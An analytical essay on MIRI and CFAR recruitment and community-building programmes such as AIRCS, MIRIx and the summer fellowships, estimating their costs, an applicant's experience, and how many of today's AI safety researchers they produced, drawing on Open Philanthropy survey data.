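MIRI had planned to pay professors' salaries for a summer while they worked with its researchers. The plan turned into a three-week colloquium, which MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held at MIRI's offices from 27 May to 17 June 2016. More than 50 people from 25 institutions came, with about 15 there on an average day. The program included 17 talks, one of them by Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and weekend workshops on subjects such as how to make an AI system's reasoning visible. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, entry and meals were free, and MIRI helped some attendees with travel and hotels.

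Most of the speakers already worked in AI, so the colloquium did more for community building than for recruitment. Some attendees, for instance, used OpenAI's software to build simulated environments for testing AI safety problems. Conversations with Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei and Christiano helped start the project. All three also advised Open Philanthropy on its largely negative review of MIRI's research that year. People who doubted agent foundations could evidently still find visiting MIRI useful. Attendees liked the colloquium but wanted more structure, and MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused.

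MIRIx, a scheme for local groups, required much less from everyone involved. Garrabrant and some friends wanted to run small workshops, and MIRI suggested the name after TEDx, the independently organised version of the TED talks. In May 2014 MIRI (2014) began offering money to mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who wanted to do the same. A workshop could be just a few friends reading MIRI's papers over snacks and then going out to dinner. MIRI hoped to get more people thinking about AI safety and to find people to invite to its main workshops or hire. It sponsored 36 events in 2015 and eventually listed 15 groups, from Vancouver to Kagoshima, but gave no total cost.

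*MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a meeting in February 2015 at which four people discussed three pieces on logic and decision theory. Three months later, Eisenstat attended the first of MIRI's summer workshops. MIRI wanted MIRIx to work this way, but his attendance doesn't show that MIRIx recruited him, because he had organised the February meeting and so already knew MIRI's work.

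### Workshops for programmers

When MIRI turned to engineering-heavy research in 2017, it set out to hire about ten research staff within two years, and it now needed programmers as well as mathematicians. It looked for them at AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a workshop series it began with CFAR in February 2018. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of classes, talks and walks at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay. MIRI invited people from communities whose way of thinking it liked, such as functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions. It paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world.

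MIRI and CFAR ran eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019. CFAR's staff estimated that about 15 people attended each one, which makes roughly 240 places over two years. Some of these went to people who came back for alumni workshops. CFAR (2019) reported that about half of the curriculum was rationality training and half was about alignment, including approaches other than MIRI's.

MIRI didn't publish a separate cost for AIRCS, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that it spent about $3.75 million, some $950,000 more than it had first projected. About $300,000 of the excess went on a new office, $170,000 on interns and $54,000 on grants to people retraining for alignment work. That leaves about $430,000 for AIRCS, pay rises, visas and everything else. If MIRI had budgeted nothing for the eight workshops and didn't underspend elsewhere, each workshop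 cost it at most about $53,000, or roughly $3,500 per participant. CFAR was also spending about a third of its staff time on AIRCS, and it is unclear how much of that MIRI paid for.

MIRI wanted the workshops to produce good discussions, help participants better judge whether and how to contribute, and show who might join MIRI or another alignment group. MIRI (2019) told donors that its hires and job trials typically came from the AIRCS workshops. CFAR acknowledged that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, so the case for its recruitment depended partly on that research. It advised donors who thought the research had little value to lower their estimate of CFAR accordingly.

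### An applicant's experience of AIRCS

Arthur Milchior, a logician who applied unsuccessfully to MIRI, gave the most detailed account of how these purposes combined. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to his review of AIRCS and of MIRI's application process, and to the discussion that followed with MIRI and CFAR staff.

Milchior, a former postdoctoral researcher who sometimes programmed, applied in 2019 after seeing an appeal to software engineers by Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also worked on recruitment. He took an online quiz and had two hour-long calls, in which he made clear that he had only skimmed MIRI's work and wasn't convinced that AI posed a serious risk. MIRI then paid him for a 14-hour programming task and invited him to a workshop before deciding on his application.

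At the workshop, instructors asked participants to practise CFAR's techniques on a real problem, either in AI or in their own lives. One of Milchior's biggest problems was that he needed a job, but the instructors helping him with it might also give MIRI their opinion of him. He had the same difficulty with circling, a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling. The assessment undermined the training for Milchior because someone who hopes for a job has good reason to keep doubts and weaknesses private.

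It also hindered the discussion of AI. Shlegeris gave a talk that compared the computing power of machines with that of brains and of evolution, and asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Milchior thought it ignored how technology develops, because complicated programs don't work until somebody has made a long and specific effort to build them. He raised a milder objection instead, because he found the real one hard to put into words and suspected that it would not help his application. MIRI therefore missed a criticism it had asked for and some evidence of how he thought.

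A MIRI employee told Milchior to treat the workshop as a chance to meet people, not as a job interview. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris told him that MIRI would not take his application further. Replying to the review, Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had been decisive. He had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to join at once, but had thought him able enough to be worth taking a chance on. Milchior answered that he would have liked to know this before he came. Shlegeris believed he was unusually open with applicants and had warned Milchior about the awkwardness. Milchior accepted that he might have forgotten the warning.

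Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, replied that AIRCS was only partly a way to recruit for MIRI, and that she hoped its graduates would follow many paths in AI safety. Milchior's case shows how the assessment could discourage them from doing so. He reasoned that if MIRI did not think he could help full-time, he was unlikely to be of use part-time, and he doubted that he would take up the subject. He had come for a job more than for the cause, so he may not be typical. But most people an employer assesses don't get an offer, and some of them will conclude that they can't contribute anywhere in the field. A funder who is paying for recruits to the field, and not just to MIRI, should count that as a drawback.

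The purposes were also complementary. MIRI learned far more about a candidate from four days together than from two phone calls, and CFAR hoped this familiarity would improve the quality of MIRI's hires. Milchior said he would have found the workshop easier if he had already known MIRI's decision, but then the decision could not have drawn on what staff learned there.

Milchior's review has some errors. Shlegeris thought Milchior had misinterpreted several people, another participant corrected his version of a talk, and Milchior agreed that his memory of a busy few days was imperfect. He and Shlegeris agree on the main point, that the workshop decided his application.

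### Complaints and replies

Milchior wondered what AIRCS was for, and so did another participant, who asked staff why the group was circling when it had only four days and was supposed to be talking about AI. Milchior heard, among other answers, that useful ideas might come from unrelated fields, and that MIRI might one day need many people at short notice and could then call on its alumni. He still left without knowing what he could do about alignment. CFAR similarly wrote that it had been "really quite bad at explaining its goals", even to its own staff.

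There was social pressure as well. When Milchior kept questioning the case for AI risk, a MIRI employee told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand it. This may have been an honest opinion, but hearing it from a possible employer discourages further questions. One person familiar with such events replied that most attendees found it easier than Milchior did to ignore the presence of potential employers. He added that the same tension existed at many gatherings in the San Francisco Bay Area and that he didn't know what to do about it.

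The organisers worried about frightening people. Salamon asked one group to list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea, and Milchior came away believing she had told participants not to discuss the subject with anyone who hadn't asked about it. She replied that this was her own habit, not a workshop rule, and that people often do better when they take in a difficult topic at their own pace. Milchior felt the staff cared about the participants. But he also reported that a MIRI researcher was unwilling to lecture on how soon dangerous AI might arrive, not wanting to be the one to tell everybody they were going to die. Milchior thought hearing this was much of the reason for coming.

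Running the workshops was hard on the staff. CFAR's employees typically spent about a third of their workdays at workshops, where they worked for nearly all their waking hours. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left by the end of 2019, five said burnout was a substantial part of the reason. CFAR was considering month-long breaks between periods of workshops. One reader suggested hiring more people to handle logistics, but a former employee who had left "fairly burnt" in 2018 replied that a shortage of logistics staff had little to do with the burnout. CFAR had also changed its policies on hiring, admissions and conduct after investigating its own mistakes in the community dispute that had led it to cancel a fundraiser.

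In 2021, Jessica Taylor published a first-person account of distress around MIRI and CFAR. MIRI had hired her as a researcher in August 2015, and she had left by late 2017. Her account mainly concerns her time as an employee and the social circle around the two organisations, so it is weak evidence about how attendees were treated at the workshops and fellowships.

### How the programmes ended

The last research workshop on MIRI's list was a weekend in July 2018 for its own interns and those of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI gave no reason for stopping, but AIRCS had begun that February and was taking over much of MIRI's recruitment. The last known summer fellowship was in August 2019. A few months later MIRI was considering a shorter course for 2020, but it is unclear whether the course took place.

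MIRI planned ten AIRCS workshops for 2020, but the series stopped early that year, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. By 2023 MIRI was not actively planning more, though it left open the possibility. It mentioned the pandemic when dating the last workshops but did not say that the pandemic was why they stopped. The pandemic would explain why a residential course with international flights stopped in spring 2020, but not why it never resumed. MIRI's change of direction is a likelier reason for that. AIRCS existed largely to staff MIRI's engineering-heavy research, and MIRI had less need of new programmers after Soares judged in December 2020 that this research had largely failed. MIRI discontinued MIRIx in 2024, again without giving a reason, the same year it parted ways with its Agent Foundations team.

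Open Philanthropy recommended the largest grant, $7.7 million over two years, in February 2020, when the AIRCS workshops were about to stop. Neither Open Philanthropy nor MIRI could have known that they would, but the grant can have paid for very few of these workshops, which had been bringing new people in.

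## How many of today's AI safety researchers came through these programmes?

Probably a few percent of today's AI safety researchers came through these programmes. The share was larger in 2020, perhaps as much as a third, because the field was much smaller then. Neither MIRI nor CFAR seems to have published a complete record of alumni, so both figures are estimates based on attendance, a few reported careers and outside counts of the field. They cover the summer fellowships and AIRCS but not the research workshops of 2013 and 2015, which would add at most 70 people, some of whom also attended a fellowship.

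### Attendance

The five summer fellowships had about 109 places, if the first one took the minimum of 14 people that its organisers wanted. The true number may be slightly lower, because the 2018 notice, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, told applicants to expect 20 to 24 other participants, whereas MIRI later reported 30 places.

AIRCS was larger, with roughly 240 places by the end of 2019. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records that CFAR had gone on sabbatical by June 2020 because of the pandemic. Two more workshops before then would bring the total to 270 places. If one place in eight went to a returning participant, about 235 people attended AIRCS, and the two programmes together reached between 300 and 350 people.

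That is at least twice the number of people doing technical AI safety research worldwide in 2020. Most attendees therefore can't have been working in the field, and the estimate should count only the much smaller number who were.

### The size of the field

Estimates of the number of AI safety researchers vary widely by source. In July 2015 MIRI wrote that fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment a year earlier. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a figure of about 50 technical researchers for 2015. A commenter who was around at the time guessed that there were at most 30, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. The analyst's model assumes that every organisation has had its current number of safety staff since it was founded, so it counts the 30 people now listed for Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards.

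*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes a 2017 estimate by the career advisers at 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on AI safety. A range of 30 to 100 for 2016 is consistent with both estimates.

A better starting point for 2020 is CFAR's December 2019 count of 66 technical alignment researchers at five groups: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists another 79 people at other organisations that existed by 2020. The total is 145, but most of those other organisations were probably smaller in 2020 than they are now, so the field then had perhaps 100 to 150 technical researchers.

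One analyst estimated that by 2025 the field had about 600 technical researchers, plus 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. The analyst looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what they called an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025. The analyst replied that some of the increase came from a change in the model. At the estimated growth rate of 21 percent a year, even 600 researchers would have grown to roughly 730 by 2026.

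All these counts leave out most academics who work on related problems without calling it AI safety. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that their contribution is at least of the same order as that of the effective altruist groups, though its author has little confidence in the exact numbers. Including these academics would lower the alumni share at every date.

### The share at three dates

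A low estimate would count only the people whom MIRI and CFAR reported in technical safety roles. MIRI said that one full-time and two part-time researchers had come from the 2015 fellowship. CFAR said that 12 AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research by December 2019, but that three of them had since left and were not employed as alignment researchers. This gives three people in 2016 and 12 in 2020.

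This estimate must be too low, because it includes nobody from the later fellowships. The high estimate assumes that three in 14 participants in every fellowship became safety researchers, as in the first. The 28 places up to 2016 would then have produced six researchers, and the 109 places up to 2019 about 23. Adding all 12 of the AIRCS graduates brings the second figure to 35. CFAR said that the effects of such programmes often took a couple of years to appear, so the high estimate for 2025 is double that, or 70.

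| | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers in the field | 30–100 | 100–150 | 600–1,200 |
| Fellowship and AIRCS alumni among them | 3–6 | 12–35 | 12–70 |
| Alumni share | 3–20% | 8–35% | 1–12% |

The true figures could lie outside these ranges. The low figure for 2025 assumes that nobody left the field after 2019, which is unlikely, and the high one assumes that the first fellowship was typical, though MIRI had unusually many openings in 2015. The fall in the programmes' share after 2020 is much more certain than the figures. If the programmes had put 35 people into a field of 100, and all of them had stayed as the field grew to 600, their share would still have fallen from 35 percent to about 6 percent.

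CFAR published a much higher figure. Of the 66 researchers it looked at in five groups, 38 (58 percent) had attended "a workshop of some sort". But this includes CFAR's general workshops on reasoning, which were not specifically about AI. It may also include people who were already working as researchers when they attended, since CFAR held a workshop for MIRI's researchers in November 2017 and another at the Future of Humanity Institute. CFAR thought that workshops had played "some non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of the 66 careers, or 23 percent. That is well within the range in the table, although it also covers workshops of every kind.

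CFAR didn't say how many of the 38 worked outside MIRI, but MIRI reported that month that a new arrival in February would bring its research team to 20, so it had about 19 researchers at the time. Even if all 19 had attended a workshop, the other 19 attendees must have worked at the remaining four groups, where they made up 40 percent of the 47 researchers, so attendance was common well beyond MIRI. The same calculation doesn't work for the 15 careers that a workshop helped to cause, because all 15 could have been at MIRI.

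### What attendees did next

MIRI hired four research fellows in 2015, but it can't credit most of them to that summer's programmes. Patrick LaVictoire joined in March, and two more researchers had agreed to start by the end of the fellowship's first week. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) wrote that the workshops and the fellowship led directly to two job offers. The offers went to Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász, who planned to join later.

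Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic at Berkeley, attended the same fellowship. He became a research associate, a part-time role that MIRI had just begun to pay for, and helped Garrabrant with his research. He is probably one of the two part-time researchers MIRI had in mind. When Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 in 2016, it saw only limited improvement at CFAR over the previous two years, with the fellowship as a possible exception. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes Open Philanthropy's understanding that the fellowship had been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI".

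Eric Bruylant was already strongly interested in AI safety when he came to the 2015 fellowship. While he was in California for it, he heard about Arbital, a start-up building an online platform for discussing complicated subjects, and he joined in 2016 to build up its community of users. Yudkowsky had thought of the idea and advised the company, but explaining difficult subjects is useful whether or not agent foundations succeeds.

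AIRCS graduates went to a wider range of organisations. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had been a software engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise, attended a workshop and then joined MIRI in 2018. By the end of 2019 MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates, and others had accepted positions at the Future of Humanity Institute, the research nonprofit Ought and OpenAI's alignment team. About 210 people had attended by then, and CFAR counted 12 of them, or roughly one in 17, in technical safety research. If those 12 include all six of MIRI's hires, the other six, or about one in 35 attendees, worked or interned elsewhere.

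CFAR judged that AIRCS had played a non-trivial causal role in nine of the 12 cases. Its estimate that August was lower. CFAR knew of eight alumni with new full-time jobs in AI safety, and about half of them said the workshops had played a substantial part. The two estimates are compatible, because the later estimate of nine includes internships and "non-trivial" is a lower standard than "substantial". A donor could reasonably use either four or nine as a starting estimate of how many researchers AIRCS had added.

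Internships are harder to trace. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2018) lists Evan Hubinger and Linda Linsefors among the MIRI interns at a joint workshop in August 2018. MIRI hired Hubinger the next year. It said its hires typically came from AIRCS, but this doesn't establish that Hubinger attended AIRCS, so the estimates above leave him out.

### Recruits to MIRI's own research

Garrabrant's recruitment doesn't support the secondary rationale, because the value of recruiting him depends entirely on the value of his research. He was primarily responsible for logical induction, the result that helped MIRI win its larger grant in 2017. If logical induction is valuable, the funder should have doubted the research less. If it is worth little, the fellowship took a talented mathematician away from a postdoctoral position in combinatorics and into work of little use.

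The same circularity affects anyone who came to MIRI through a workshop and worked on its theory, until that person does something else of value. This argument therefore depends more on what the members of the Agent Foundations team have done since MIRI parted ways with them in 2024 than on what they did before.

Not everyone at MIRI worked on agent foundations. Hubinger planned to work on a problem in Paul Christiano's approach to alignment, which tries to train a trustworthy AI system by having people supervise it with the help of other AI systems. The hires from AIRCS arrived during MIRI's unsuccessful engineering-heavy research, so funding them was largely a bet on MIRI's judgement about research rather than on agent foundations.

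The fellowship was more exposed to this problem than AIRCS. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* describes the fellowship as aimed more at people interested in the parts of embedded agency, MIRI's later name for many of the questions in agent foundations. All three researchers whom MIRI credited to the first fellowship went to work for MIRI.

Excluding MIRI's staff greatly lowers the estimate for 2020. Of the 12 people in the low count, the three from the fellowship all worked for MIRI. Six of the AIRCS graduates probably went elsewhere, and as many as three of them may have since left. That leaves three to six people, or 2 to 6 percent of a field of 100 to 150. This surely undercounts the fellows who found work outside MIRI, since it includes none from 2016 to 2019, but nobody has published their number.

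### What would the recruits have done otherwise?

In January 2017, CFAR published case studies of alumni who worked on existential risk, with the alumni's own guesses about where they would have been without CFAR (CFAR 2017). CFAR chose the alumni and wrote the accounts, and it had good reason to look for successes in AI safety because it had announced a new focus on the field only a month earlier. Most of the MIRI researchers in the case studies had attended CFAR's general workshops, and only Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen had come through the fellowship that MIRI paid for.

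Garrabrant, MIRI's best-known recruit from the programme, had made progress on some of MIRI's problems before he attended. He had a year of graduate school left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral position. The fellowship led him to choose MIRI, and he finished his doctorate in five months. He guessed that without the fellowship he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoctoral position instead.

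LaVictoire went to a CFAR workshop in 2012, when he couldn't decide between academia and data science. The workshop strengthened his ties to people around MIRI, and he later attended MIRI's workshops and helped write a paper. He thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 percent to about 60 percent, but warned that he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions. If he stayed for three years, that 30-point rise would be worth 0.9 years of research.

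We can work through Jessica Taylor's case more fully because we know roughly when she worked at MIRI. She attended a CFAR workshop in January 2015, joined MIRI that August and had left by late 2017, after about two years. She estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that she would never have joined without the workshop. Otherwise, she would have joined later. She didn't say how much later, so we assume a delay of half a year and the same leaving date.

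- At 10 percent, the workshop adds 0.1 × 2 years for the chance that she never joins, and 0.9 × 0.5 years for the chance that she joins late. The total is 0.65 years.
- At 50 percent, it adds 0.5 × 2 years and 0.5 × 0.5 years, or 1.25 years in total.

CFAR could therefore claim eight to 15 months of Taylor's research at MIRI, while simply counting hires would give it credit for the full two years. The gain to AI safety was smaller, because her default plan was to do machine-learning research at Google, where she hoped to have some effect on safety. If a quarter of that work had been as useful as her work at MIRI, the gain would be six to 11 months.

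Those months may still have been valuable in a way that supports the secondary rationale. Taylor led MIRI's second research agenda, on machine learning, and Soares guessed that MIRI would probably not have had one without her. He also believed that if a researcher had not joined between 2013 and 2016, MIRI would usually have had a smaller team, because there was no comparable candidate to hire. His view counters the objection that someone else would have filled the post, but not the objection that Taylor would have done something useful at Google.

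A single recruit can also bring in others. Benya Fallenstein was already collaborating with MIRI but was reluctant to leave her doctoral programme, until a conversation with CFAR staff in July 2013 helped her work out why. Soares said MIRI took him on because Fallenstein asked about him, and that getting involved would otherwise have taken him at least a couple more years. Counting attendees does not capture this effect, although here both recruits went into MIRI's own research.

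Victoria Krakovna is the best example of someone who ended up elsewhere. She had given little thought to AI safety when she attended a forerunner of CFAR's workshops in the summer of 2011, a year before MIRI spun CFAR off. She met people from the Boston rationality community there, later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and was working on DeepMind's safety team by 2017. She thought she would have been less likely to work on AI safety without that community, and credited the connections she made at the workshop with drawing her further into it. Her research at DeepMind doesn't depend on agent foundations. But she attended before the summer fellowships and AIRCS existed, so her career is weak evidence of what a grant to either of them would achieve.

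CFAR repeated the exercise more systematically later in 2017. Of its 894 alumni, CFAR (2017) identified 159 whose expected impact had gone up substantially, with CFAR playing a significant role. Fifteen of them had worked at or with MIRI, and 19 at other organisations in effective altruism or AI, such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Another 28 were preparing for careers in technical safety but had neither a job in it nor a record of relevant work. About half of the alumni didn't answer the survey, so there may have been more, but CFAR's own staff decided who qualified.

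By CFAR's scoring, participants in its AI programmes, including the summer fellowship, gained about 3.3 times as much expected impact as people at its ordinary workshops. This doesn't show that funding more fellowships would produce similar gains, because the programmes attracted people who already cared about AI, and CFAR cautioned that the factors that predicted a gain in impact had not necessarily caused it.

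CFAR also interviewed its most influential alumni and asked each of them what "counterfactual you" would be doing. The wording was meant to discourage politeness, since people flatter themselves by answering that they would have done well anyway. It completed 22 profiles, 12 of people who worked directly on AI safety. The workshops helped such people change jobs, finish degrees early or take their own ideas seriously, but all 12 had known about AI safety before they first came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight.

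## What do people in the field say brought them into it?

People who work on AI safety and related problems mostly credit university groups, career advice from 80,000 Hours, people they know, and a few authors. In surveys, they have also often credited Yudkowsky's writings and CFAR, but MIRI itself less often.

The most detailed evidence is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. CFAR had earlier asked its own alumni what its workshops had done for them. Open Philanthropy instead asked people with promising careers what had helped them, so respondents were comparing CFAR and MIRI with everything else that had influenced them.

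### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

Eli Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the purpose of the survey was to improve grantmaking for community building. Rose worked on it with Claire Zabel, who led those grants. They invited 242 people who were doing or considering "longtermist priority work", meaning work that Open Philanthropy thought especially important for the long-term future. Many of them worked on risks from advanced AI, on biosecurity, or on building up effective altruism and neighbouring communities. About 90 percent (217 people) responded, which is a very high rate for a questionnaire that probably took around three hours, though each respondent received $200 for themselves or a charity.

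Rose and Zabel asked advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers might do an unusual amount of good, rather than drawing a random sample. As a rough test, a person qualified if the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to the adviser's second-favourite organisation to prevent that person from being permanently barred from the field. Rose and Zabel also looked for people whom the advisers had come to rate much more highly since mid-2017, to learn about programmes that were still influencing people.

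Some advisers worked at organisations the survey covered and may have thought first of people their own organisations had helped. Leaders of several of these organisations, including MIRI and CFAR, also commented on the design.

The respondents were highly educated and closely involved in effective altruism. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), 39 percent had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61 percent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Their work ranged from technical AI research and government policy to theoretical research on which global problems matter most. A biosecurity specialist had little reason to attend a course on MIRI's mathematics, so MIRI may have mattered more to the group's technical AI researchers than to the group as a whole.

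### Four measures of influence

Respondents first described how they had come to their work. They then listed anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, and chose the four factors that had mattered most. This second question covers more than what brought them into the field, because someone who had worked on AI safety for years could credit CFAR with better habits of thought, or MIRI with a job.

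Open Philanthropy asked about 34 particular influences only after this. They were organisations, written works, and places to meet or talk, with MIRI, CFAR, LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writings as separate items. For each one, respondents said whether it had helped or hindered their impact, and whether slightly, moderately or a lot. They could answer "a lot" at most three times for helping and three times for hindering. Finally, they named the three influences that had helped them most.

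Open Philanthropy calculated four measures from the answers:

| Measure | What it counts | Had respondents been shown the 34 influences? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-factor listings | An influence's share of all the "four most important factors" | No |
| Free-text mentions | The share of respondents who mentioned an influence anywhere in their recollections | No |
| Impact points | An influence's share of all the points from the help-or-hinder ratings | Yes |
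| Top-influence listings | An influence's share of all the "three most helpful" choices | Yes |

Open Philanthropy calculated impact points from respondents' ratings of each influence. An influence gained 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and lost the same amounts for the three degrees of hindrance. If a respondent gave one influence several ratings, Open Philanthropy averaged them, so someone who said that an influence had helped them and also slightly hindered them contributed (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 point. Each influence's share was its total points divided by the total for all influences. Open Philanthropy chose the values of 1, 3 and 10 itself, and a different scale would have produced different shares.

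Open Philanthropy also calculated a weighted version of each measure, because it thought some respondents' careers were worth far more than others. Each person's weight represented the expected altruistic value of their career, so two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one with a weight of 100. Suppose one respondent with a weight of 10 says that a workshop helped a lot (10 points), and another with a weight of 100 says that it helped slightly (1 point). The first respondent supplies 10 of the workshop's 11 points before weighting, and 100 of its 200 points after.

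The weights came partly from the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, the same group that had set the size of MIRI's grants in 2019 and 2020. If its members thought highly of the careers MIRI had influenced, that would have raised MIRI's weighted scores, so the scores aren't an independent check on the committee's grants. Open Philanthropy warned that the weights were rough guesses, but its main results changed little when it left out the people it knew least about, roughly the bottom 30 percent by weight.

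### Where the credit went

Before the survey, Open Philanthropy thought a few community-building efforts might be more than 100 times as influential as the others. The spread in the results was much narrower. No influence received more than 10 percent of the impact points, and the highest-scoring one received about 40 times as many as the lowest.

Seven influences did well on most of the measures:

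- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute
- the writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom
- the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer
- Yudkowsky's writings

OpenAI, CFAR and LessWrong formed a second group, which matched the first on some measures and did worse on others. Rose points out that some individuals' writings influenced respondents at least as much as organisations did.

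MIRI is in neither group. The first group required a top-ten score on many of the measures, and the second required a score near the top on some. So MIRI didn't do consistently well, although it could have reached the top ten on a single measure. Its rank could be anywhere from just below CFAR to the bottom of the list, because Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure. It feared that readers would think worse of low-scoring organisations than the evidence justified. Every influence finished with a positive total of impact points, so on balance the respondents thought MIRI had helped them.

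MIRI probably received fewer than 16 of the 867 unweighted top-factor listings, or less than 2 percent. In the published figures, the Centre for Effective Altruism, CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute ranked third, fourth and fifth on this measure, although fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed each of them. If MIRI had ranked above them, Open Philanthropy would surely have put it in at least the second group.

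That figure is small partly because respondents could list anything, and about half of the listings, such as "my mom" and natural altruism, had no clear connection to effective altruism or its neighbours. Rose also thought it worth knowing if even five such respondents said that something had meaningfully affected them, because Open Philanthropy expected so much of each one's career. Each organisation had so few listings that a handful of different answers could have changed the order.

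### Credit for the joint programmes

Some respondents named AIRCS or the summer fellowship as a top factor or influence. Open Philanthropy credited half of each such listing to MIRI and half to CFAR, a split that Anna Salamon of CFAR had recommended.

A donor considering paying for another AIRCS workshop should care about all ten people the workshop helped, whichever organisation gets the credit. MIRI's score therefore understates how much respondents were helped by programmes that MIRI paid for or helped to run. CFAR's score has the same problem, but CFAR also had its general workshops, which had reached many more people. When Open Philanthropy explained CFAR's place in the second group, it mentioned both the general workshops and CFAR's support for AIRCS and the fellowship. This is the survey's best evidence for the secondary rationale, because it means the joint programmes helped enough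 people to contribute to a leading score.

The equal split applied only to answers that people wrote in their own words. In the help-or-hinder ratings, a former fellow could say that MIRI, CFAR, or both had helped a lot, and if they said both, one summer course could earn 20 points.

The survey also counted the writings of Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known author, separately from MIRI. They were in the first group, and Open Philanthropy asked respondents not to include them when rating LessWrong. A funder who thinks MIRI deserves credit for those writings would rate it much higher than respondents did.

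### Negative reactions

Open Philanthropy classified ten of the 34 influences as part of or close to the rationality community, a network of people interested in clearer thinking that grew up around LessWrong and CFAR. Respondents more often had negative feelings about these ten than about the others, and more often said they had been a hindrance, though some of the ten scored very well. Negative ratings were rare overall, making up less than a tenth of the points for all but a few influences.

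Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, an open survey of the effective altruism community with about ten times as many respondents, contains a similar hint. Highly engaged respondents were more likely than others to say that LessWrong had a negative effect on their involvement. But they were also more likely to say this about the Effective Altruism Forum and personal contacts, perhaps because they had more experience of all three. More than half of all respondents reported no negative influence from any of the listed factors.

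These figures probably understate the harm, because someone whom a workshop or an online argument had put off entirely would not have been in either survey. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2016 that MIRI's manner was driving mainstream researchers away from AI safety. Its survey could not test this, since it had invited only people who were doing or considering the work. Arthur Milchior, who left AIRCS doubting that he would take up the subject, is the kind of person it would have missed. (Open Philanthropy did hear from people who had been partly put off, and it encouraged them to be frank. It also knew who they were, and many of them might one day want a grant.)

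### How far to trust the answers

The survey mostly recorded effects from 2015 to 2018. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and it usually took another two to four years before an adviser would think of recommending them. The survey is a fair test of MIRI's summer fellowships, since four of the five known ones took place in this period. It is a weaker test of AIRCS, because half of the workshops held by the end of 2019 took place that year, and their participants had had little time to become known. It is a poor test of MIRI's years as a movement-builder, because the Singularity Summits, the early years of LessWrong and the 2013 research workshops came before this period. Anyone they had brought in by 2012 was unlikely to be a recent discovery in 2017.

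Respondents also gave different answers depending on how Open Philanthropy put the question. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the measures that followed the list of 34 influences, but only 13th or 15th when people had to think of influences for themselves. Local effective altruism groups came first, or tied for first, without the list, and fourth or seventh with it. Some people may have answered the easier question "do I like this?" instead of "did this help you?", and some may have wanted to be polite to a funder. The list may also have reminded them of real effects they had forgotten. Open Philanthropy was more suspicious by default of the answers given after the list, but it had no clear view on which kind was more accurate overall. It recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

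Another problem was that respondents could credit their own employers. OpenAI did much better on the weighted measures because its staff tended to have high weights and to say that OpenAI had increased their impact. MIRI's staff could say the same about MIRI, which would raise its score without supporting the secondary rationale, because a job at MIRI increases someone's impact mainly through MIRI's own work.

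Open Philanthropy also did not adjust the results for cost. An organisation that spent $100,000 helping ten people would receive the same credit as one that spent $10 million helping ten people to the same extent. Even if MIRI had scored highly, a donor could not have learned from the score whether MIRI achieved these effects cheaply or what the next grant would add.

Finally, people's accounts of what influenced them can be unreliable. Open Philanthropy checked 50 respondents in detail and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves. They named one of the 34 influences among their four most important factors, then ranked a different one above it when they saw the list.

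### What changed by 2023

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya Bergal, who works on its grants for building up the field, published some of the results three years later. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports how many of 329 people named each influence among the four most important for their careers, again without a list to choose from. These are some of the answers:

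| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit | 9 | 3% |
| MATS, a research training programme | 6 | 2% |

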